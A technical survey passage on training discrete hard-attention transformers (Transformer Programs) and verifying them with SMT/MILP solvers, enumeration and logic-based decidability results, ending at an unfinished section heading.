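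Accuracy per token can make a model look much better than it is. A program that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right has still produced a wrong answer. In an October 2026 preprint, Lee and colleagues retrained Transformer Programs on the same seven tasks and two forms of addition, and also measured *sequence accuracy*, the share of inputs for which every scored position is correct. They trained 48 model sizes with five random seeds each on all nine tasks, or 2,160 models. These are the scores of the best baseline they selected for each task:

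| Task | Correct tokens (%) | Fully correct sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 |
| Frequency ranking | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35 | 95.75 |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The addition task uses one- or two-digit numbers. In the version with hints, a letter before each digit marks its place in the number. Lee and colleagues corrected two faults in the existing data generator, one of which had limited the second number to a single digit, so their addition scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

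An addition example has at most five scored positions. If errors at 75% token accuracy were independent, about 24% of answers would be entirely correct, but only 2.73% are. The token score also counts the filler symbols after an answer, so a model can get some tokens right without doing the addition.

The table shows selected models, and other seeds often did much worse. Over five seeds, sequence accuracy ranged from 32.0% to 97.5% on double histogram, 24.0% to 39.7% on addition with hints, and 6.7% to 19.1% on frequency ranking. Three of the five seeds for plain addition scored zero. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about what a Transformer Program can learn. A program can also score 100% on sampled inputs and still be incorrect, as a solver check showed for one of the histogram models.

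### Accuracy lost while hardening

The clearest drop in accuracy after hardening is in an addition model that Lee and colleagues saved after 71 of 500 training epochs. The soft model had a sequence accuracy of 90.50%, but the Python program extracted from the same checkpoint got all the answer digits right in 14.16% of 5,000 examples.

The soft model was scored on filler positions as well as digits and the program only on digits, so the difference in scoring probably makes the drop look smaller than it was. The checkpoint's age is a more plausible explanation for the drop. If the run followed the default annealing schedule, the temperature was still about 1.3 at epoch 71. Many choices would then have been blends of several options, and extraction replaced each blend with a single option.

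Later modules learn to work with these blends. For example, if a head averages two candidate variables, the lookup table that reads its output adjusts to the mixture. Once the head has to choose one variable, the table receives an input that training has not prepared it for.

Continued training lets the later modules adapt, but it does not always restore the lost accuracy. The same addition run ended at 56.12%, well above the early program but 34 points below the soft peak. The seed with the best final score in this set of runs, 69.60%, was not the one with the highest soft peak. Soft accuracy was therefore a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint or a seed.

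On the double histogram task, final accuracy can depend heavily on the seed. Lee and colleagues trained five models on data with more examples of high counts, and all five exceeded 99.89% sequence accuracy while they were soft. Four then lost accuracy as the temperature fell, and the final scores were 100%, 96.9%, 92.1%, 77.3% and 32.0%. By contrast, in the runs that Zhang and colleagues tracked for the Discrete Transformer, the discrete network caught up with the relaxed one after a delay.

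This failure differs from the one in translation. Xu and colleagues used one-hot attention in the forward pass throughout training, so the rest of the network never came to depend on blended values. Their model's weights and other internal quantities also stayed continuous, whereas a Transformer Program must discretise its variable choices and matching rules as well as its attention. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences matters more.

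### Attempts to stabilise training

Lee and colleagues tried several changes to the training procedure. One adds an entropy term to the loss, which depends on how widely the model spreads probability over its options. Another raises and lowers the temperature in three cycles instead of lowering it once. They also built their own version of Adaptive Transformer Programs. The table gives final accuracy per token over five seeds:

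| Task | Training procedure | Mean (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Comparison model | 91.6 | 89.5–94.2 |
| Addition | Entropy term, with longer training and more data | 93.0 | 90.3–97.0 |
| Frequency ranking | Standard | 81.8 | 80.9–82.4 |
| Frequency ranking | Adaptive variant | 65.0 | 60.1–68.9 |
| Frequency ranking | Cyclic temperature | 55.4 | 47.6–59.3 |
| Frequency ranking | 50,000 examples requested instead of 20,000 | 69.2 | 68.0–70.1 |

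The recipe with the entropy term improved three seeds and made two worse, including the one that had been best without it. These runs also used twice as many epochs and more data, so the entropy term may not have contributed to the 1.4-point gain in the mean.

The drops in score on frequency ranking are too large to be explained by seed variation, because the best seed of each modified procedure scored below the worst seed of the standard one. The result for the adaptive variant contradicts Lai-Dang and colleagues, who reported a gain on the same kind of task. That gain is therefore not easy to reproduce, but Lee and colleagues used their own implementation, which also changed how the model represents its inputs, so their experiment cannot identify which component caused the drop. The lower score with more data is harder to explain, because the extra examples came from the same natural distribution.

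Changing the mix of examples helped more. For addition, Lee and colleagues controlled how often each combination of one- and two-digit numbers appeared, with 55% of examples adding two two-digit numbers. Sequence accuracy rose from 2.73% to 58.48% without hints, and from 39.66% to 65.20% with them. Larger models with different training lengths reached 76.30% and 84.22%. These experiments also requested 50,000 examples instead of 20,000, so the new mix was not the only change.

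Most of the test sums had probably appeared in training. The procedure did not keep test inputs out of the training data, and there are only 12,100 possible inputs even if numbers may start with a zero, which is fewer than the number of examples requested. The best plain addition model still failed on almost a quarter of the test examples, so its main problem was fitting the data with discrete components rather than generalising to new inputs.

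For frequency ranking, Lee and colleagues added examples with tied counts and reported a sequence accuracy of 57.60%. They measured this on the soft model, so it does not show that the deployable program improved.

### Failed optimisation or too little capacity

Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures of Transformer Programs mainly to optimisation, because a person can write correct programs for many of the tasks that training does not solve. Their reversal experiment supports this view, since training failed even though a two-layer solution existed. They also concede that their restricted modules may be less expressive than those of a standard transformer.

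When a trained model fails at a task, a hand-written program that solves it is evidence of failed optimisation only if the program fits inside that model. Lee and colleagues wrote such programs for seven tasks and recorded their sizes, but did not claim that these were the smallest possible. Their programs use two layers for reversal and three for sorting, both within the one to four layers used in training, so the remaining errors on these two tasks point to optimisation.

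Their addition program takes $n + 2$ layers for numbers of $n$ digits, because a carry may have to pass through every column. It therefore needs four layers for two-digit addition, the most that any baseline had. The hand-written version pads both numbers to the same width, so it does not solve exactly the trained models' task. The improvement with rebalanced data is more direct evidence that most of the baseline's errors were not due to a lack of layers or heads. Sequence accuracy rose by more than 55 points with the same number of layers, heads and feed-forward modules, although each variable could take 16 values instead of 13.

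The bracket programs need six layers, more than any baseline had, so the baselines' errors on brackets might have come from too little depth. To test this, Lee and colleagues trained six-layer models with five seeds, but none learned a fully correct program. For one type of bracket, the best model reached a sequence accuracy of 97.55%, below the 98.60% of the best baseline. For two types, the scores ranged from 81.90% to 96.50%, compared with 95.75% for the best baseline.

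For frequency ranking, the cause is still unclear. The hand-written program has only two layers, but its lookup table grows roughly as $N^V$ for sequences of length $N$ and a vocabulary of $V$ symbols, which gives about 262,000 entries when $N = 8$ and $V = 6$. A feed-forward module in the design of Friedman and colleagues reads only two variables, so with eight values per variable its table has 64 entries. The hand-written program therefore does not show that the trained models could have represented a solution.

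## What solvers have proved about trained hard-attention models

The main evidence about solvers and trained hard-attention models comes from Transformer Programs. Lee and colleagues trained programs for nine small tasks and searched them for errors with TransformerProgramVerification, an existing open-source tool that translates a trained model into constraints for Z3. Only half of the heads in these models use unique-hard attention; the rest are numerical heads, which add up values from all matching positions. Both types are discrete, so the solver never multiplies a continuous query by a continuous key.

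### One query from start to finish

Each query concerns one saved model, one task and one input length. In the histogram task, every position must output the number of times its value occurs in the input. A query for this task proceeds as follows:

1. The tool rebuilds the discrete model from its saved weights.
2. It translates the attention heads, lookup tables and classifier weights into logical constraints.
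3. It fixes the allowed symbols and the total length $N$, which includes special tokens. With $N = 8$, the input is a start marker followed by seven values from 0 to 5.
4. It adds the negation of the task property, which says that the output at some position differs from the correct count.
5. Z3 searches for an input that satisfies all the constraints. If it proves that there is none, it returns "unsat".
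6. If Z3 finds an input, the tool runs the extracted Python program on it. The input counts as a counterexample only if the program's answer is wrong.
7. If the program's answer is right, the tool excludes this input and repeats the search, up to twenty times.

Lee and colleagues treat a query as inconclusive if it reaches the limit of twenty, runs out of time or returns "unknown". If $p_i(x)$ is the model's output at position $i$, the histogram query asks whether

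$$\exists\, x \in \{0,\dots,5\}^7,\ \exists\, i: \quad p_i(x) \ne \sum_{j=1}^{7} \mathbb{1}[x_j = x_i].$$

The sum on the right comes from the definition of the task. Taking the correct answers from the training data would have hidden one of the errors described below.

When Z3 returns an input that the program handles correctly, the constraints don't match the program on that input. Excluding the input is safe because the replay has confirmed the program's answer. However, the fault that caused the mismatch could also make Z3 miss a real error elsewhere, so an "unsat" result is only as reliable as the translation. The translation has to be precise enough to preserve small differences between scores. At one position in a frequency-ranking program, the two highest label scores were 13.77100 and 13.76628, which both round to 13.77.

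The property being checked can also be weaker than the task. For frequency ranking, the tool checks that the answer covers the distinct values and that their counts never increase from one to the next, but not that values with equal counts are ordered by first appearance. Any violation is a real error, but an "unsat" result would not have proved that the program does the whole task.

### An error behind a perfect test score

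One baseline histogram program answered every sampled test input correctly. The verifier then found that the program fails on an input of seven 4s, where it outputs 6 at every position instead of 7. Its numerical head counts the seven occurrences correctly, but its classifier can only output the labels 1 to 6 because the training data contained no example with a count of 7.

Such examples are rare in random data. Only 6 of the 279,936 possible sequences of seven values repeat a single value throughout, so 20,000 random sequences of this length would contain 0.43 of them on average. A test set sampled the same way is likely to lack them too.

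The missing label does not explain every error. Lee and colleagues ran a second baseline, with the same architecture but a different random seed, on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values. It failed on 42: all 6 inputs in which a value occurs seven times, and 36 of the 216 in which the most frequent value occurs six times, although 6 was an available label. A test set of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random from these sequences would miss all 42 failures about 78% of the time.

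Lee and colleagues then changed the training data so that 45% of the examples had high counts, and retrained the whole model with five seeds. All five retrained models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. They verified this by running the models on every input, without using Z3.

A trace of one retrained model with a perfect score shows that it reaches its answers indirectly. When the input is seven copies of 4, the count of 7 raises the score of label 6 and lowers the score of label 7. Another operation adds the counts from all seven positions to get 49, which raises the score of label 7 enough for the model to choose it, by 67.8 to 54.4. The model is correct throughout the tested domain, but because its rule depends on this balance of weights, there is little reason to expect correct answers on longer inputs.

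### Repair was less reliable for sorting

The first sorting program also scored perfectly on its sampled test set, but it turned six copies of 3 into a 1 followed by five 3s. The task has 19,530 possible inputs, and five models trained on ordinary data each failed on between 4 and 20 of them.

The method that repaired the histogram models made sorting worse. With 45% high-count examples, all five models correctly sorted six copies of any value, but the average number of failures rose from 11 to 48. Reducing the share of these examples to 15% or 30% raised the average further, to 101 and 230 respectively. Lee and colleagues suspected that the repeated difficult examples were displacing distinct ordinary ones, so they kept a set of distinct ordinary examples and added difficult cases to it.

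With 30% difficult cases, this mixture produced one model with no failures. The other four seeds had 1, 2, 4 and 68 failures, so the average of 15 was still higher than with ordinary training. At 50%, every seed had failures. The one correct model came from about 30 exploratory retraining runs, but the number of attempts doesn't weaken the proof, because enumeration checked the model on the whole domain.

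### Outcomes for the nine tasks

The table shows the models selected after the training experiments. The accuracies come from sampled tests.

| Task | Fully correct sequences (%) | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | No error in 335,922 inputs | Enumeration, all five seeds |
| Sorting | 100.00 | No error in 19,530 inputs | Enumeration, one seed of five |
| Double histogram | 100.00 | No error for one to seven values | Z3 up to six values, enumeration for seven |
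| Reversal | 99.79 | 3, 1, 3 becomes 3, 3, 3 | Python program |
| Brackets, one type | 98.60 | Accepts an invalid prefix as incomplete | Python program |
| Brackets, two types | 96.50 | Error on a sequence of 15 brackets | Sampled test, as Z3 ran out of time |
| Frequency ranking | 57.60 (soft model) | 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 gives 4, 1, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1 | Python program |
| Addition | 76.30 | 19 + 22 gives 31 | Python program |
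| Addition with hints | 84.22 | 9 + 99 gives 107 | Python program |

Double histogram is the only task for which the solver gave a positive guarantee. The guarantee covers one program on all 55,986 possible inputs of one to six values, and enumeration extended it to seven values. The training data included sequences of up to eight values, so the 1,679,616 possible inputs of eight values remain unchecked. The program came from the only one of five seeds that kept its perfect score while its choices were hardening.

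The enumerations used the discrete neural models for histogram and sorting, and the extracted Python for double histogram. Friedman and colleagues designed the extraction to preserve the function exactly, but Lee and colleagues evaluate the model and the Python separately in case they differ.

None of the guarantees extends beyond a fixed input length. Covering every length requires other methods. For example, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) applies model checkers to C-RASP, a small programming language for concepts that transformers can express.

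### When a solver is better than enumeration

Z3 took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to solve the query for double histogram at a total length of 7. At length 8, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length.

The solver had no advantage in proving correctness on domains as small as that of the length-7 query, which covered only 46,656 inputs. Running the program on every input would have been faster than the solver at any speed above about eight inputs per second. This also tests the program itself, so the result does not depend on a translation into constraints.

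Adding one position multiplies the number of inputs by six, while the encoding grows much more slowly. In the encoding with selection variables, the program's 32 heads that copy from one position would need 1,568 binary variables at length 7 and 2,048 at length 8, an increase of 31%. But the solving time rose by a factor of more than 4.8, which suggests that Z3 found few ways to rule out many inputs at once. Lee and colleagues caution that the timings for this program do not establish a general rule.

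A solver can be more useful for finding errors than for proving there are none, because it can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a proof has to exclude every input. The task with two types of bracket has about 1.07 billion sequences of 15 brackets, far more than the other tasks. On this task, the tool found an error in a baseline model, and a replay in Python confirmed it. But that model also failed on about 4% of sampled inputs, so ordinary testing would have found an error quickly. Z3 timed out on the six-layer model in the table, although the model failed on 3.5% of sampled inputs.

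A solver is most useful when the domain is large and errors are very rare. None of the nine tasks had both features. The histogram and sorting models had rare errors, but their domains were small enough to enumerate. Continuous inputs cannot be enumerated, so an exact proof requires a solver or another symbolic method.

### What binarised networks have reached

Binarised neural networks are an older example of training discrete units and then verifying them. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. These networks have no attention, but as with an argmax, the step from off to on has no useful gradient, and each unit needs a binary variable in the solver.

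In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) trained nine such networks to recognise handwritten digits, then used Gurobi to determine how far an image could change before the network might misclassify it. They measured this as the sum of the changes to all pixels, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They could not have checked every possible change individually, because there are more than 15 billion ways to choose just four of the 784 pixels.

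The table gives results for the smallest network, one of medium size and the largest. The last two columns show the largest change that each method could prove harmless within an hour, averaged over ten images:

| Units in each hidden layer | Test error (%) | Separate problem per wrong digit | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 7.53 | 7.23 | 7.23 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5.08 | 5.55 | 7.35 |
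| 500, 300, 200, 100 | 2.32 | 0.64 | 3.88 |

The encoding needs no artificial margin for strict inequalities, because every unit's weighted sum is a multiple of 1/255 in the first layer, whose inputs are pixel values, and a whole number in later layers.

The first method in the table solves nine problems, one for each wrong digit. Kim and Luedtke merged them into one by giving each wrong digit a 0–1 variable and requiring the variables to sum to 1. They then linearised the products of these variables with the outputs of the last hidden layer. This is mathematically the same construction as selecting a position and copying its value. On the problems used to compare the two versions, the merged version reduced the average time for the largest network from 2,852 to 711 seconds. Selection constraints can therefore work well in a trained discrete network, but this problem involved only one choice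 among nine options, whereas a transformer makes one choice per query and head.

Analysing one layer at a time brought further gains. For each unit, the method checks whether the possible outputs of the previous layer can switch it both on and off. If only one state is possible, the method fixes the unit's variable to that state. It then looks for pairs of units that can never take a certain combination of values, such as both being on. These checks involve a single layer and no big-M constraints, so they are much easier than the full problem.

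Across 445 test problems, adding both kinds of constraint to the merged formulation cut the average number of branch-and-bound nodes from 9,228 to 7 and raised the number of problems solved within an hour from 376 to 431. Kim and Luedtke did not test the corresponding constraints for attention, which would identify positions that argmax can never select and pairs of selections that can never occur together.

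### Circuits with sparsemax attention

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* applies SMT methods to trained transformers, but these use sparsemax attention, which can blend several positions. It verifies *circuits*, which are small sets of connections inside a model that perform a particular task. Its claims apply to a circuit and a fixed list of inputs, not to the whole model.

The first experiments used a model with about 8,000 parameters. It learned to choose the closing quotation mark or closing bracket that matches an opening one, with 128 possible inputs per task. The verifier proved four properties of the circuits for both tasks:

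- The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program on every input.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task do not alter the choice.
- Removing any one connection changes the choice on at least one input.
- Changing each coordinate of the final internal vector by up to 0.01 does not alter the choice.

The first three properties concern a finite list, so running the circuit on all 128 inputs, with and without each connection, would be enough to check them. Only the last covers infinitely many cases. Without a final normalisation step, it has a simple exact test. Suppose the chosen token $y$ leads another token $t$ by a margin $m$, and the output layer gives them the weight vectors $u_y$ and $u_t$. Changes of up to $\epsilon$ per coordinate can never reverse their order if and only if

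$$m > \epsilon \sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|.$$

The changes enter after the last attention head, so they cannot affect which positions the model attends to. The guarantee therefore does not show whether a small change to the input can alter which position a head selects, which is the main robustness question for hard attention.

Proof attempts succeeded less reliably with normalisation. The original model used a piecewise-linear substitute for layer normalisation, and its circuits passed verification. For a retrained copy with the same design, the solver returned "unknown" on half the inputs for each task, because the permitted changes could cross from one linear piece into another. The tests found no wrong choices, and a copy without normalisation passed verification at every tested size of change.

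The number of constraints gives a rough idea of how much each component adds to the solver's work. A quotation-mark circuit needed about 113,000 constraints per connection with the normalisation substitute and 66,000 without it. Replacing learned attention with a symbolic rule reduced the count to 31,000. The last figure comes from a circuit with different connections, so the comparison is approximate.

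At the scale of GPT-2 small, the products inside attention made direct encodings of the learned circuits intractable, so the researchers changed the model. They first removed layer normalisation through further training, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. They then replaced the learned scoring in selected heads with rules that depend only on the tokens and their positions, and retrained only those heads' value and output matrices. The final circuit for closing quotation marks has three connections, which lead from the token embeddings through one feed-forward module and one rule-based head to the output.

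Verifying all four properties on 1,280 prompts took 66.6 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search. Once a prompt is fixed, the rule determines the attention pattern and exact arithmetic determines which linear piece each feed-forward unit is on, so the circuit reduces to a calculation with fractions. The tool does this calculation for each prompt, then uses the formula above to extend the guarantee to a continuous range of changes to the final vector. Building the general SMT encoding for a single prompt took about 494 seconds.

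The guarantee also does not show that the full model relies on the verified circuit. When the experiment disabled the two heads it had replaced, the rest of the model still chose the correct quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. The solver also found that the claim fails on a short input outside the list.

### The missing test on continuous inputs

No published study appears to have trained an argmax-attention model on continuous inputs and then proved its robustness exactly with a MILP or SMT solver. The closest result for attention is from Liao and colleagues, who exactly encoded a lane-change model that takes continuous inputs but uses sparsemax instead of argmax.

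## Proving properties for inputs of every length

The guarantees of Lee and colleagues cover only fixed lengths. More solver runs cannot extend them to every length, because each encoding with selection variables is built for a fixed number of positions. A proof for all lengths needs a finite description of what the network does on any input. Under certain conditions, a network with unique-hard attention has such a description, though it can be enormous. No general method for proving properties at every length can exist for networks whose attention averages.

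### When the length is fixed

Suppose the input has $n$ positions with continuous values and every score is linear, for example because queries depend only on position. A counterexample then has a short certificate: the position that each query selects and the phase of each ReLU, active or inactive. With these choices fixed, the selection rules, the ReLU phases and the negated property become linear inequalities in the input, and a linear program finds a suitable input in polynomial time. (Maximising a shared margin $\delta$ takes care of the strict inequalities.)

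Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. The two-layer network with 128 queries has $2^{512}$ combinations of selections, but checking one certificate takes one linear program. The problem is also NP-hard, since verifying a ReLU network without attention is a special case.

If queries and keys both vary continuously, the same guess leaves quadratic inequalities over the real numbers. Known algorithms decide such systems in polynomial space, but nobody has shown that the problem is in NP in general. One obstacle is that the only solutions may be irrational, as with $x^2 = 2$, so a certificate cannot simply list the values. With discrete inputs, the certificate is the input string itself, and running the network on it checks the claim, whatever form the scores take.

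These certificates are short only relative to the input length $n$. If $n$ has no limit, the shortest counterexample may be far longer than the description of the network.

### From an attention head to a formula

The language of a network that accepts or rejects strings over a finite alphabet is the set of strings it accepts. Many properties reduce to whether a language is empty. For example, to prove that the network never accepts a string with an unmatched bracket, a verifier checks that the language of accepted strings with unmatched brackets is empty.

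Yang and colleagues obtained their result on star-free languages by translating between masked unique-hard transformers and linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false at each position of a string. The formula "$\varphi$ since $\psi$" is true at a position if $\psi$ was true at some earlier position and $\varphi$ has been true at every position in between. The formula $P\varphi$ is true at a position if $\varphi$ was true at some earlier position.

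Take a head that sees only earlier positions and gives the symbols a, b and c the scores 1, 1 and 0, whatever the query. These formulas describe what it copies:

| Copied symbol | Rightmost rule | Leftmost rule |
|---|---|---|
| a | c since a | $P(\text{a} \wedge \neg P(\text{a} \vee \text{b}))$ |
| b | c since b | $P(\text{b} \wedge \neg P(\text{a} \vee \text{b}))$ |
| c | $P\,\text{c} \wedge \neg P(\text{a} \vee \text{b})$ | $P\,\text{c} \wedge \neg P(\text{a} \vee \text{b})$ |

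At the last position of "cacbcc", the rightmost rule copies b and the leftmost rule copies a. To prove that the rightmost head copies a only if an a came earlier, an LTL solver searches for a counterexample, which is a string that satisfies "(c since a) and not $P\,$a". No string of any length does, so the property holds for all inputs.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, extended this translation directly to whole networks. For every layer and every vector $v$ that the layer can output, they build a formula $\varphi_v$ that is true exactly where the output is $v$. Suppose the query position holds the vector $u$ and the selected position holds $w$. Under the rightmost rule, this case has the formula

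$$\varphi_u \wedge \big(\text{lower} \ \text{since}\ (\varphi_w \wedge \neg P\,\text{higher})\big),$$

where "lower" means that a position holds a vector scoring below $w$ for this query, and "higher" means that it holds one scoring above $w$. Every position after the selected one must score lower, and no position before it may score higher. The formula for an output vector joins all the pairs $(u, w)$ that produce it with "or".

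The translation computes all the scores in advance, so query–key products cause no special difficulty. The translation needs a finite set of vectors, which unique-hard attention provides because it copies existing vectors and uses scores only to rank positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that the number of bits per value is polynomial in the network's size and independent of the string's length.

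The formulas still grow quickly. The earlier four-symbol example has up to 16 vectors after one layer and 256 after two. Written out pair by pair, the second layer's formulas refer to first-layer formulas about 4,000 times, and the third layer's formulas refer to second-layer formulas about 17 million times.

### Conditions for the translation

The exact match with star-free languages depends on strict masking, under which a position cannot attend to itself. Yang and colleagues showed that if positions can attend to themselves, the network cannot distinguish a symbol from several copies of it in a row, as in "ab" and "aab".

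The correspondence with the logic covers only position encodings that take finitely many different values over all lengths, which excludes encodings that give every position its own value. Sines and cosines with rational frequencies are covered because they repeat. They also let the transformers recognize languages that are not star-free, such as the set of even-length strings of a's, and the logic then needs extra symbols for these position patterns.

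The weights may be any rational numbers. The results also hold at fixed precision, as long as the hardware always adds numbers in the same order. Layer normalisation makes a MILP encoding harder, but it does not prevent the translation, because it acts on each position separately and so keeps the set of vectors finite.

The alphabet must be finite too. *The Power of Hard Attention Transformers on Data Sequences* (Bergsträßer, Köcher and colleagues) studies inputs that are sequences of rational numbers. A unique-hard transformer can check that each number is more than twice the previous one, but no finite automaton can, even with arithmetic tests on its transitions. The translation therefore doesn't provide a way to prove properties for every input length when the inputs are sensor readings or other continuous data.

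### Counters of doubly exponential size

A small network can force its shortest accepted string to be very long. Bergsträßer and colleagues start with strings that count in binary:

$$0000\,t_1\#\;0001\,t_2\#\;0010\,t_3\#\;\cdots\;1111\,t_{16}\#$$

Each $t_i$ is a symbol from a small set. At every #, a rightmost head finds the previous #, and the network checks that the number has increased by one. The shortest accepted string has 96 symbols with four-bit numbers and about 23 million with 20-bit numbers, although the network grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

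The next step arranges many such counts into a grid with $2^N$ columns. Each cell contains its $N$-bit column number and a tile, and neighbouring tiles must match along their shared edge. One head finds the previous cell in the row. Another finds the cell in the same column of the previous row, using the score

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \big(p_k q_k + (1-p_k)(1-q_k)\big),$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the bits of the two column numbers. The sum counts matching bits, so it reaches $N$ only when the columns are the same. A penalty excludes positions that do not end a cell, and the rightmost rule picks the latest match.

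A row can now represent the memory of a computer, and the tiles can be chosen so that each row follows from the previous one by one step of computation. The network then accepts exactly the records of successful computations. Deciding whether it accepts anything is therefore at least as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponentially large memory.

Emptiness is also in EXPSPACE, because the LTL translation produces a formula of at most exponential size, and existing algorithms can check whether an LTL formula is satisfiable in space polynomial in its size. Together with the hardness result, this makes emptiness EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two networks accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

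Bergsträßer and colleagues obtain the longest counters by using a machine that counts from all zeros to all ones on $2^n$ memory cells. The machine needs at least $2^{2^n}$ steps, and the grid has at least as many rows. For $n = 6$, that is about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ rows. Writing down the shortest accepted string at a billion rows per second would take nearly 600 years.

Under standard assumptions, the worst-case running time of any algorithm for emptiness is doubly exponential in the size of the network. Even without unproven assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, because EXPSPACE is strictly larger than the class of problems solvable in polynomial space. For ReLU networks of fixed size, ruling out a polynomial-time algorithm still depends on P being different from NP.

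Checking inputs up to a bounded length could, in principle, prove a property for every length. Every such network has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size, and an automaton that accepts any string accepts one no longer than its number of states. If a solver found no accepted string up to that length, none would exist. But the counter networks show that the limit cannot be much lower in general, and that the automaton may be doubly exponentially larger than the network. Converting the network to a deterministic automaton is therefore not a shortcut, even though checking emptiness and equivalence takes time polynomial in the automaton's size.

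### Averaging makes the problem undecidable

Average-hard attention can compute proportions, so even the doubly exponential limit no longer applies. In *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025), Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every average-hard or softmax transformer, whether it accepts at least one string. This holds even for transformers with two attention layers, one head per layer, and no masks or position encodings.

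The proof turns a polynomial equation into a network. In the equation $x^2 - 2y^2 = 1$, for example, $x$ is the number of a's in the string and $y$ is the number of b's. The string "aaabb" with an end marker has six positions. The first layer gives all positions the same score and averages their one-hot vectors, so every position then holds the proportions 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 for a, b and the marker.

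The network multiplies by masking and averaging again. If $u$ is 0 or 1 and $r$ lies between 0 and 1, then $\max(0, r - (1-u))$ equals $ur$. With this, the network keeps the value 3/6 at the three a-positions and sets it to 0 elsewhere. The second layer's average is then $3 \times \tfrac{3}{6} \div 6 = \tfrac{9}{36}$, which is $x^2$ divided by the squared length. The same procedure gives 4/36 for b and 1/36 for the marker. Since $9 - 2 \times 4 - 1 = 0$, the network accepts.

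The network accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation, as the answer to Hilbert's tenth problem established. The construction needs at least two layers, and two are enough even for equations with higher powers, because extra letters can stand for intermediate products and reduce the equation to quadratic ones.

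All the scores in this network are equal, so softmax at any temperature assigns the same weights as average-hard attention, and the result also holds for a sharper softmax. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the input length, so no fixed precision is enough for all inputs. The theorem therefore does not apply to a deployed model that rounds to 16 or 32 bits. It also does not apply to unique-hard attention, which never averages.

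Sälzer and colleagues also trained softmax models to recognise strings in which the number of b's is at most the $k$-th power of the number of a's, for $k$ from 1 to 5. Accuracy was about 99% for strings of up to 500 symbols and 94% to 97% for strings of 501 to 1,000. This is weak evidence that training finds high-degree polynomials. For $k = 5$, any string of up to 1,000 symbols with at least four a's meets the condition, because $4^5 = 1{,}024$, so the model could do well by recognising strings with very few a's. Sälzer and colleagues did not verify the trained models.

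### Counting programs and model checkers

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues took a more practical approach using C-RASP programs, which compute true-or-false values and whole-number counts at each position, such as the number of opening brackets so far. A program that recognises balanced brackets counts both kinds, records a violation whenever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and accepts the input if the counts are equal at the end and no violation has occurred.

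One method translates such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an infinite stream of values. A count becomes a stream that increases by 1 at each position where the condition holds and otherwise stays the same. A finite string becomes a stream when an end marker and endless filler are added to it. Kind 2, a model checker that uses SMT solvers, then tries to prove that a claim holds at every position of every possible stream. It can do this by induction, showing that the claim holds at the first position and that each step preserves it.

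The method can check whether a program accepts every string, whether two programs accept the same strings, and whether one accepts only strings that the other accepts. If a check fails, Kind 2 returns a string as a counterexample. Emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP too, so the checker may never finish.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 18 languages in two tasks, with a limit of 300 seconds each. In minimisation, a search by random mutations looked for a small program equivalent to a given one. In constrained learning, the program had to fit 1,000 labelled examples and accept only strings that a given specification allowed. Each counterexample from Kind 2 went back into the search. Minimisation succeeded on 15 languages and constrained learning on 11. The table shows five of them:

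| Accepted strings | Minimisation: search / checking (s) | Constrained learning: search / checking (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Even-length strings of a's | 1.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 8.3 |
| A block of a's, then a block of b's | 7.7 / 46.8 | 10.2 / 8.9 |
| Majority of one letter | 4.8 / 19.9 | 61.4 / 8.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 27.7 / 41.7 | No solution in time |
| Equal blocks of a's, b's and c's | 88.7 / 42.4 | No solution in time |

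Checking took between 10 and 91 seconds in the successful minimisation runs, spread over 4 to 27 rounds. These proofs cover inputs of every length, but they establish correctness only relative to the specification. For majority, the text describes strings with at least as many a's as b's, while the printed program accepts those with at least as many b's as a's. This may be only a misprint, but if a specification did contain such a mistake, anything proved equivalent to it would have the same mistake.

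None of the verified programs came from a trained transformer, so the proofs are no evidence about networks trained on the same tasks. Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on some of the same languages for comparison. One language consists of up to four alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a's. Minimisation produced a program for it that was provably equivalent to the specification, but the trained transformer was right on only 66% of strings of up to 50 symbols and about 50% of longer ones.

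C-RASP also describes a different kind of attention from unique-hard attention. It can compare counts, which unique-hard attention cannot do for inputs of every length. But it cannot express "c since a" over the three symbols of the earlier example, so it cannot represent that simple rightmost head.

The model checker could still be useful for argmax models. In Lustre, the rightmost head copies a if the previous symbol was a, or if the previous symbol was c and the head also copied a at the previous position. This needs one Boolean variable and no counter. A whole masked unique-hard network would become a finite-state program, for which a complete model checker always finishes in principle. Each formula would also need only one variable, however often other formulas refer to it. Jiang and colleagues did not test this approach, and no published study appears to have applied it to a trained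 argmax transformer.

### Hard in theory, hard after training?

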